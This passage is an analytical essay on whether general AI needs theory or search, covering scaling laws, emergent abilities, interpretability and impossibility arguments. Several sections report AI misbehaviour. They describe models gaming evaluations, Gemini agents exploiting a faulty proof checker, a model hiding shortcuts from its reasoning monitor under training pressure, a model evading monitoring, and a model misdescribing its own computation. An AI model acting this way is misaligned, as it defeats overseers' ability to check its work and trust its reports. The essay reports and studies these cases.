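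People also disagree about whether the models create knowledge or only recombine it. The statistician who disproved the conjecture said that the model had joined known methods in an unusual way and that the result was "not especially surprising". This distinction seems less useful than it first appears, because much human mathematics fits the same description. How present systems learn is a stronger reason not to call them generally intelligent. A person doing an unfamiliar job for a month usually gets much better at it, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it has to rely on notes and its current input.

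In the ordinary sense of intelligence, which includes learning as well as solving problems, today's AI systems are general in range and above human level in some fields, but not yet in all. Most participants in the debates of 2005 to 2008 expected far less from search with so little theory.

### The record against the predictions

Loosemore suggested to Goertzel that an AGI might work only if its symbols held numbers with no obvious interpretation. Language models store what they know in roughly this way, and designs built on explicit statements have not produced anything comparable.

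His advice to stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system has done less well. The transformer's designers were trying to make good use of parallel hardware, not studying how people think. Developers did stay close to people in another way, by training models on human writing, but this training copies what minds produce rather than how they work. His call to build many systems and look for regularities has done better. Developers now routinely train series of small models that differ in one setting, though to choose learning rates rather than to study concept-builders.

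Yudkowsky expected compact insights to make the work easier, and the record partly supports this. Residual connections can be written in one line, and the attention formula is not much longer. Yang's corrections for network width even follow from a theory. However, these insights all concern training, not what a trained model has learned.

The same gap appears in the models' behavior. Fable 5 described its repeated runs in the Epoch test as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. OpenAI's own documentation says the record-holding model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Owen and Bye had transcripts of both models' reasoning but could not tell how far the inflated results came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

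## Whether emergent abilities of AI models can be predicted or explained

Loosemore argued that nobody can work out the behaviour of a complex system from the rules for its parts. Language models are a good test of this claim because developers know these rules exactly and can record every number inside a model while it trains. Researchers can try to predict what a model will be able to do and to explain afterwards how it does it.

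### Scaling laws

People forecast a model's average error at predicting text better than anything else about it. Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over a large sample is the model's loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

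$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann's group fitted the five constants to the measured losses and got *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since no one can predict every next word with certainty.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, with 0.05 due to limited size and 0.25 due to limited data. A model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would take roughly as much computation and should reach a loss of 1.94. Hoffmann's group trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

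A drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means the typical probability of the right token rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Despite this small change, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. The formula predicted the change in loss but did not cover exam scores.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. So one important feature of the whole system can be predicted from two coarse-grained variables, without tracking billions of weights. Researchers found this scaling law by measurement, much as Bedau suggested for gliders, and its constants are uncertain. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 to data read off one of DeepMind's graphs, they got noticeably different values. These findings don't refute Loosemore's claim about derivation,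 and the history of scaling laws supports his advice to build many similar systems and look for regularities.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities of larger models. They added to the usual definition the requirement that an emergent ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute that followed, gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

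In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
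|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is correct, raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement with size looked much smoother. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks through their choice of scoring method.

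Wei's group had already noticed that loss often falls smoothly while accuracy jumps, so the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggested. Berti and colleagues also object to the kind of partial credit that Schaeffer's group used, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer. If the right sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low.

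Even where the arithmetic fully explains a jump, it may not help much with forecasting. Users usually need the whole answer to be right, and with a fairly precise forecast of accuracy per token, between 0.93 and 0.97, the score on the whole answer could still be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

Some jumps persist under smoother scoring. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhengxiao Du's group trained models of three sizes and scored them by the probability they gave to the right choice. On some tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose abruptly.

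A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues better explains both sides' evidence. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting weights. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models got larger. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result within single training runs. Abilities appeared abruptly, at times that depended on the starting weights, and larger models gained them earlier and more often.

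This could also explain why another group found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests when it compared thousands of publicly available models. If each model acquires an ability suddenly but at a different point, the average over many models will rise gradually. In that case, individual models do improve suddenly, but nobody can predict exactly when from a model's size alone.

### Forecasting particular abilities

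Researchers have since tried to predict scores on particular tests, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve for one laboratory's models but went up and down for another's.

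Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They trained their own models at Apple, up to 17 billion weights, and fitted a simple law for accuracy *Q* as a function of training computation *C*:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Each time *C* grows enough to halve the right-hand side, the accuracy becomes the square root of its previous value. An accuracy of 0.4% would rise to 6%, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. So a smooth law can produce a curve that looks as if an ability appeared suddenly.

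Krajewski and colleagues used the law to forecast scores on twelve tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The forecasts were wrong by about two percentage points on average, and by almost six on a set of school mathematics problems. Their method probably did better than the 39% figure suggests because all their models followed much the same recipe. But when they fitted the law, they left out any model that scored less than five points above guessing. They could therefore forecast how fast an ability would grow once it was visible, which is easier than forecasting that it will appear.

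Forecasters who want earlier warning need a measure that registers progress before a model can solve the task, as partial credit does in a search. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each step of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet find the crucial step may still assign it a high probability. The paper combines several such measures to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text.

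Forecasters can also work without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on records of other models' training to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve. Its forecasts are useful, but the network would itself need to be explained.

The most interesting forecasts use knowledge of a mechanism. Language models learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, the model assigns a high probability to "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". In small transformers, this takes two components. The first marks each token with the token that came before it, and the second searches for a token whose mark matches the current token and copies the token it finds. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained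 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. When the first component formed in each model predicted almost exactly the order in which the models would acquire induction, typically 15% of the training run in advance.

Howe then tried to break this rule with an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. In ten runs set up so that induction could not develop, the first component formed anyway, and the simple rule wrongly predicted induction every time. A rule based on several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Understanding the mechanism therefore made it possible to fix a forecast that the correlation alone got wrong. This supports Yudkowsky's view of the value of understanding, though only for small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already knew.

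All these methods also need a test for the ability, so they can't predict one that nobody has thought to test for. Training on text doesn't determine everything a model can do, either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models that used similar amounts of computation can perform very differently because of later stages of training.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

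Krakauer and colleagues think the argument about sudden jumps in ability is largely irrelevant. A program may do nothing useful until its last loop is written and then work, but nobody would call that sudden improvement emergent. On their account, a language model's ability is emergent only if the network has organised itself so that a simpler, higher-level description predicts its behaviour without reference to individual weights. By this standard, how suddenly an ability appears does not determine whether it is emergent.

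They discuss a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board, which would be a simpler description of this kind. But another study concluded that the picture was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. So they leave the case open.

Berti and colleagues describe a stronger candidate, which Yang and colleagues found in 2025. Models learned from examples whether three-item lists follow the pattern ABA or ABB. Some early components turned each item into an abstract symbol, later ones continued the pattern in symbols, and the last ones turned the predicted symbol back into a word. The researchers could read the symbol from inside the model with more than 98% accuracy, even for words they had not used to develop their method. They found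 the same three stages in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion weights, but not reliably in the much smaller GPT-2 models. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although it describes only one of the models' many abilities.

They accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, but say that emergent *intelligence* remains unproven. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, but we don't call it intelligent because it can't connect its functions or adapt them to new uses. They say human intelligence does "more with less". For example, physicists took the inverse-square law from gravity and applied it by analogy to light, sound and electric charge.

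Krakauer and colleagues' definition seems more useful than their verdict. It requires a description that someone could use to predict a model's behaviour, which a builder needs to vouch for the model. Their comparison with calculators is less convincing, because engineers put each function into a calculator deliberately, whereas nobody programmed the stages for ABA patterns into a language model. Models have also combined known mathematical methods in ways that experts had missed. The argument about efficiency is stronger, since models need far more data and energy than people do, but that counts against calling them intelligent only if intelligence includes efficiency by definition.

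### A network that researchers explained completely

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the whole algorithm that one small transformer had learned for modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to add them and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 was 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the others right too.

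The researchers found that it treated numbers as positions around a circle. It represented the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that says how many times the circle winds round as *a* goes from 0 to 113. It then combined the two inputs using a formula from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right. The winding takes care of the remainder automatically, because adding 113 brings you back to the same place.

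A single value of *k* would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda's group checked the explanation by interfering with the network. It failed when they removed the five waves, but did better than before when they removed everything else. They also tracked the waves during training and found that the network had been building them for thousands of passes through the data before its success on new pairs suddenly rose. The rise came when the network discarded what it had memorised. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore have a gradual cause, but nobody could have measured that cause without knowing what to look for.

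Nobody had designed this algorithm or predicted that the network would find it. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that modest changes to the network could lead it to learn a different method for the same task, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from this "clock" algorithm. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to a similar one. But Depen Morwani and colleagues then proved that, for a simplified network, the solution that most clearly separates right answers from wrong ones must be made of such waves. This is a mathematical link between how a network learns and what it learns, which Loosemore thought builders would not have. The proof came only after someone had seen the solution, much as the theory of superconductivity came after superconductivity was discovered.

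### Looking inside larger models

Researchers have so far explained only small parts of language models, which perform an enormous number of overlapping tasks, whereas a network for modular addition performs one task with an exact answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, and the two results combine to give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one, rather than the computation it had used.

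The same researchers found that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Krakauer and colleagues quote the researchers' remark that the model's most consistent feature was "massive complexity", even in simple cases. This complexity is evidence for Hanson's view of intelligence as a mass of details. The three-stage mechanism for ABA patterns is evidence for a more orderly view, and each view may be right about different abilities. Berti and colleagues note that nobody has yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

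Researchers have also found surprising results that a higher-level theory would need to account for. For example, before a model writes the first word of a response, a simple program can use the model's internal state to predict roughly how long the response will be and how many reasoning steps it will contain. These predictions are more accurate than the ones the model gives when asked, so researchers can sometimes learn more from a model's internal state than from its answers.

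### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers are beginning to understand training. They call the coming theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, and interpretability to resemble biology. They point out that anyone training a neural network can measure every weight at every step, but they think training is still hard to understand because the network, the data and the learning rule interact in complex ways.

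Part of their evidence is a set of simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. In the simplest, two weights multiply the input in turn, so the network's output is *w*₁*w*₂ times its input, and the right multiple is *s*. If both weights start equal and very small, and the trainer follows the slope in tiny steps, the product *u* = *w*₁*w*₂ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

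While *u* is close to zero, it grows very slowly. It then speeds up, and levels off as it approaches *s*. If *u* starts at one millionth, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.9, one of strength 1 at time 6.9, and one of strength 0.5 at time 13.1. Under suitable assumptions, a larger network of this kind learns many patterns independently, each following this equation, so it acquires them in a series of jumps from strongest to weakest. Here we can derive both the jumps and their timing from the local rule.

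These networks can learn only linear relationships, which would not be enough for a language model. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable case captures only part of real learning, and that nobody has unified them. Their history of very wide networks shows how a simplification can mislead. The first theories let the number of units in each layer grow without limit, which made the mathematics easy. But in that limit the network's internal representations barely change during training, so the theories left out much of what people wanted to explain. Theorists later found another way to take the limit, in which representations do change. Yang's corrections for network width came from that work, which is good evidence that such theories can help people who build models.

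In April 2026 they still described researchers' understanding as "primitive" and said that theory played little part in day-to-day training. They also note that researchers have not found a simple way to describe the data. This may be the most serious obstacle, because much of what a language model learns comes from the text, and a theory of learning that reduced the text to a few statistics could not predict which facts or habits the model picks up.

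The kind of prediction also matters to someone who has to vouch for a system. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of averages, and give up strict limits on the worst case. That suits an engineer who wants a model to train efficiently much better than it suits Wilson's demand for predictable goals, since a model that behaves well on average may still do something terrible once. Simon and colleagues list foundations for AI safety among the theory's aims, and a better account of training could help interpretability researchers decide where to look. But vouching for a system would probably take both the theory and interpretability research, as explaining modular addition took both the equation and the inspection.

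### Effects that the builders did not intend

Developers discover many of their models' habits only after the models display them. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would be caught. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the discovery spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the program began accepting false proofs for the remaining problems.

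The agents were all the same model, but they behaved differently. Nine deliberately exploited the flaw, and five more held back until they saw others get ahead. Sixty-two never noticed it. The other 24 refused to use it, and some of them reported the cheating and asked for the results to be disqualified. Testing a single copy would most likely have revealed nothing wrong. This is a small example of the problem Loosemore raised, because what each agent did depended on what the others had already done.

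Google's October 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon describes a case in which training itself had an unwanted effect. Developers want to stop models from "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so monitors can check it for signs of reward hacking. Google analysed an existing training run that had put pressure on this written reasoning, to estimate the effect of such pressure.

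*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. By the end, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had gone from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone watching only the drop in shortcut-related words would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

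If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the change.

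This result was not a complete surprise. Researchers at OpenAI had reported in 2025 that a model they penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. From this rough regularity, people could guess which way things might go wrong, but they had no theory from which to calculate how far.

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to check its aims without understanding its weights. The check works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection even as the monitor's results improve. Google therefore avoids training models directly against its monitors, according to a passage of the safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A model may still learn to conceal its reasoning under less direct pressure. In thezvi's summary of the report, Argon can often evade monitoring when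 it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The check is thus likely to be most reliable on problems that the model can't solve without writing its reasoning down.

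## What a rigorous argument would have to show

One successful search would show that search can produce general intelligence. Showing that builders must understand intelligence first would require ruling out every search that people could feasibly run. Showing that nobody can understand it would require ruling out every useful theory, including theories that nobody has thought of yet. Claims that something is required or impossible are therefore much harder to prove than claims that it can be done, but they can be refuted with one counterexample.

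A rigorous argument would also have to specify what the developer is supposed to understand. A developer can understand how a network learns without knowing what it has learned. A developer can also know that a system's goals will stay within certain limits without being able to predict its next sentence. An argument about one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't automatically apply to the others.

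### If search is enough

An argument that search will succeed needs a defined space of designs, an estimate of how common or how reachable the working ones are, a test that recognises progress, a cost per trial and a budget. Suppose the search passes through *k* stages and can keep its progress after each one. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of trials succeed at stage *i*, each trial costs *c* and the budget is *B*, the search is affordable on average when

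$$c\left(\frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p_k}\right) \le B.$$

Thompson's tone circuit shows which of these quantities a searcher is likely to know beforehand.

| What the argument needs | Tone circuit | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Space of designs | 1,800 bits on a chip | Programs or networks of unknown size |
| Reachability of working designs | Unknown until the search succeeded | Unknown, and the history of life narrows it very little |
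| Test of progress | Difference in output voltage | Stand-ins, such as prediction error and exam scores |
| Cost per trial | Five seconds | Anything from seconds to months, depending on the test |
| Budget | A few weeks on a desktop computer | Whatever companies and governments will pay |

Thompson could not have calculated in advance that about 200,000 tests would be enough. He didn't need to, because he risked wasting only a few weeks. People can reasonably try a search without knowing how reachable a solution is, but they need that information before they can claim to know the search will succeed.

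If working designs are rare, the test needs to be very accurate. Suppose that one design in a million works and that the test wrongly passes one bad design in a thousand. Among a million designs, the test will pass about one that works and a thousand that don't. Guided search improves these odds by raising the share of good designs among the candidates, but it can also raise the share of designs that exploit flaws in the test, as the Gemini agents did with a faulty proof checker.

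Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* makes a good argument that the budget for search will grow, because computation keeps getting cheaper, and it lists many earlier successes. But it doesn't estimate how reachable general intelligence is, and its best examples are games, where trials are quick and the rules determine who has won. It gives a strong reason to bet on search but doesn't prove that any particular budget will be enough.

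### If understanding is required

Someone who thinks builders need a theory first has to explain why evolution managed without one. They could reasonably answer that evolution may have used far more computation than people have available, or that it may have been extraordinarily lucky. Yudkowsky gave the first answer when he suggested that simulated evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. His claim then depends on how much computation is required, so it needs a lower bound, meaning a proof or at least good evidence that no method can produce general intelligence with less.

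Lower bounds are very hard to prove, and nobody has found a useful one even for the central column of Rule 30. A proof covering every way of searching for a mind is therefore unlikely soon. Experiments could still support a weaker claim if they showed that well-funded searches fail repeatedly and that the same searches succeed once someone adds a particular insight. As a small example, researchers could not train very deep networks well until they added residual connections. But they found this change partly by experiment and didn't know exactly why it worked. Evidence like this shows that a search needed some human help, but not that it needed a theory of intelligence.

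It is easier to argue rigorously that we need a theory to vouch for a system. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is one in a thousand after 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. If an AI may meet situations unlike any test, or behave differently when it detects one, more testing of the same kind can't establish how it will behave in use. The tester needs some other reason to expect good behaviour, and knowledge of how the system works could provide it. That knowledge doesn't have to be complete, as the engineers' limited guarantee for Thompson's circuit shows.

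### If understanding is impossible

A proof that nobody can understand intelligence has to apply to the property someone wants to understand, at the level of detail they need. Rice's theorem and the proofs that automata are hard to predict don't meet this standard, because they are worst-case results and a builder can choose which program to check.

The most ambitious recent argument of this kind comes from the founder of a German AI company and a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no type of software, including types not yet invented, can match human intelligence or even the general intelligence of a crow. They distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with today's technology, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if no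 solution can exist for reasons of mathematics alone. They mainly claim the mathematical kind. In simplified form, they reason as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
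5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

Loosemore also thought that minds are complex systems whose behaviour nobody can derive, but he concluded that builders should experiment. Landgrebe and Smith reach a different conclusion because their first two premises amount to the claim that builders must understand intelligence before they can build it, and the other two to the claim that nobody can understand it. Their argument therefore has to meet the standards for both claims, and a working system found by search would defeat it even if they were right about the mathematics of complex systems.

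Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concentrates on the third premise. He argues that "cannot" could mean either that mathematicians know no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method exists. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but Rapaport points out that they often write of "known" or "existing" mathematics, which supports only the first. They compare their result to the unsolvability of the halting problem but offer no proof of that kind. Turing assumed a solution existed and derived a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe and Smith examine modelling methods one by one and explain why each falls short.

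A survey like that proves impossibility only if it covers every option. Rapaport gives an example of an incomplete list. Landgrebe and Smith write that there are three types of logic that a Turing machine can compute, and Rapaport names three more. AI researchers had worked on one of them for some 40 years at the university where he and Smith both taught.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection that someone may invent better mathematics. They reply that this would take "discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention by Newton and Leibniz" of calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg had concluded that no such advance was possible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Expert opinion is some evidence that a problem is very hard, but it doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved.

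### How good does a model have to be?

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. People misunderstand puns and crash cars, so a machine could make mistakes and still be as intelligent as a person. AI researchers usually want a machine that can do what people do, and it need not work the same way or copy any particular brain.

They denied that their argument depends on perfection, and their definition partly supports them, since they call a model "adequate" if any errors it makes don't matter for its purpose. But this definition makes their task harder, because they have to show both that every model of a brain makes errors and that the errors would always prevent the model from being intelligent.

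Their best reason is chaos, which makes small errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubles every day, it becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely delays this by only another 20 days. This is a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular person will do next month. But if brains are chaotic, even a perfect biological copy of that person would soon behave differently from the original, because its surroundings would differ slightly. The copy would be just as intelligent, so intelligence can't require following the same path as an existing brain.

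The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, similarly distinguishes emulating a particular system from producing another system of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict weeks ahead exactly where a hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes do.

Landgrebe and Smith also give a shorter argument: whatever runs on an ordinary computer is a "logic system" and so can adequately model only other logic systems. Jonathan Simon replies that this proves too much. The Game of Life runs on a computer and has only a few simple rules, yet people often have to run it to find out what it will do. If a model is adequate only when it predicts a system without running all of it, some complex systems might have no adequate model. A computer could still run them, and building an AI requires running such a system,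 not predicting it.

They answered that a program can imitate some of a complex system's output without being one itself. That may be true of the features they list, such as being driven by an outside energy source and having elements that change over time. But if nothing on a computer counts as complex, they have to show that intelligence needs this kind of complexity. Showing that the brain has it isn't enough, since the brain also has features, such as a blood supply, that a machine wouldn't need in order to reason. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, they cited turbulence in the brain's blood vessels, which doesn't show that reasoning depends on it.

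The book also makes testable predictions. In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith argued that neural networks can't model human dialogue because nobody can collect a representative sample of it to train them. With a thousand possible replies at every turn, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-turn conversations, which is too many to sample. But a learner that finds regularities doesn't need to see every case. The network that learned modular addition, for example, was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book and could converse on almost any subject.

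In the book's second edition (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep the core argument and maintain that it already applies to language models. They regard these models as narrow AI because they think general intelligence requires coping with new situations suddenly and without trial and error. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which were new situations in at least one sense. However, the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents several days and probably involved a great deal of trial and error. Human mathematicians also rely on trial and error, so a definition that excludes it would exclude much of what people consider intelligent.

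Others think that AI has already reached the level the book says is impossible. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) introduces an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues answer yes. The disagreement is partly about the definition of intelligence, so an impossibility claim should name in advance a task that no machine will ever perform. Landgrebe and Smith gave examples in reply to their critics, such as looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty remark. These are useful because people could see a machine succeed at them.

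### Could anything count against Loosemore?

Loosemore thought nobody could ever measure the risk he was warning about. In his reply to the blogger, he added that if he was right and researchers ignored him, they would never find clear evidence of their mistake. They would make small advances, abandon one approach for another and tell themselves the problem was harder than they had thought.

Building a human-level AI entirely from tidy parts that people understood would refute his claim that strange mechanisms are needed. But a failed project can't refute it, so until someone succeeds, evidence can accumulate only in its favor. How strongly that evidence supports the claim depends on what we would expect to see if it were false.

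Suppose we start with even odds that Loosemore is right that no tidy design can work. If he is wrong, tidy designs might still have had only a 10% chance of succeeding by 2008, because computers were slow and the problem was hard. Fifty years of failure would then raise the probability that he is right from 50% to 53%. If tidy designs would instead have had an 80% chance, the same failures would raise that probability to 83%. Loosemore said that the history was what his theory predicted, but he didn't show that a rival theory predicted anything different.

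Loosemore could reply that he was arguing from risk and so needed less proof. This is partly right, since a person can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. But they still need a rough idea of the chance of a fire, the damage it would do, the price of the policy and whether the insurer will pay. A 5% chance of wasting 40 years is an expected loss of two years, which would justify a fairly demanding precaution if it worked. Loosemore gave no estimate of the chance, and his alternative, staying close to the human design, might also have failed. Since different teams can try different methods, his argument supports moving some of them to his programme, but it doesn't show that all researchers should assume the worst.

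An argument from risk can rely on weaker evidence when a mistake would be worse. Researchers who waste decades on tidy designs can change course, but people may not get a second chance after building a hostile superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's warning can therefore justify precautions on weaker evidence than Loosemore's can. It still needs some evidence that the danger is more than barely possible, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would justify any precaution.

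### "Nobody has derived it" and "it worked"

Loosemore, like Landgrebe and Smith, relies to some extent on the inference that because nobody has derived something, nobody can. The strength of this inference depends on how many people have tried, for how long, and whether they had the right tools. Decades of failure to explain superconductivity turned out to be weak evidence that nobody could, because physicists lacked a concept they later found. Failure is stronger evidence when people can also identify the obstacle. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem shows exactly what the obstacle is, but we can't tell from the lack of a theory of the mind whether the obstacle is mathematical or researchers just haven't looked in the right place yet.

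Supporters of search make a similar mistake when they conclude from a success that no understanding went into it. The Wright brothers had an equation to guide them, and the programs that designed robot swarms used modules that people had chosen. Builders can also make the opposite mistake and credit a success to a theory that contributed nothing, as batch normalization's inventors seem to have done.

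We can find out what a piece of knowledge contributed by removing it and running the search again. The experiments with random self-replicators come close to this. Knowing a little about the programming language made random sampling about 300 times faster, roughly the speedup from eight yes-or-no answers that each halve the search. With measurements like this, we can ask how much understanding a search used instead of whether it used any.

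### Experiments that could change a fair reader's mind

Researchers could apply the same method to language models. They would remove one human idea at a time, such as attention or residual connections, and give an automated search more computation to make up for it. The search should not include a language model that has read about the missing idea, because it could put the idea back. They would then repeat the experiment with larger models. If the extra computation needed stayed at a factor of ten or so, cheaper computers could eventually make up for the missing idea, which would support the view that search is enough. If the factor kept growing with the size of the model, or no feasible search recovered the lost ability, that would support the view that builders need insight. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of search they had tried.

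Another experiment would test Loosemore's story about the concept-builders. Researchers would take a working network and replace its mechanisms one by one with ordinary code that people understand. If the finished version kept the network's abilities, it would be the kind of tidy design that he doubted could exist. If performance collapsed whenever they left out a small part that nobody could explain, and no readable substitute worked, he would look right about that network. Small experiments have had mixed results. Disabling parts that seemed to serve no purpose harmed Thompson's circuit but helped the network for modular addition. In 2008 there was no general-purpose AI to test. Systems with broad abilities now exist, so researchers can begin to measure the risk that Loosemore thought was unmeasurable.

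A third experiment would test whether people can understand a system well enough to vouch for it. One team would train several models, giving some of them hidden goals that appear only in rare situations. A second team would examine the models' internal workings, without access to those situations, and publish predictions of what each model would do in them. A control team would make its predictions from ordinary behavioural tests alone. If the second team did much better than the control team, and kept doing so with larger models and new designs, this would count heavily against the claim that nobody can understand such systems. If it did no better, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, because its methods might be immature. But a developer who had planned to rely on those methods should not use them to justify releasing the model.
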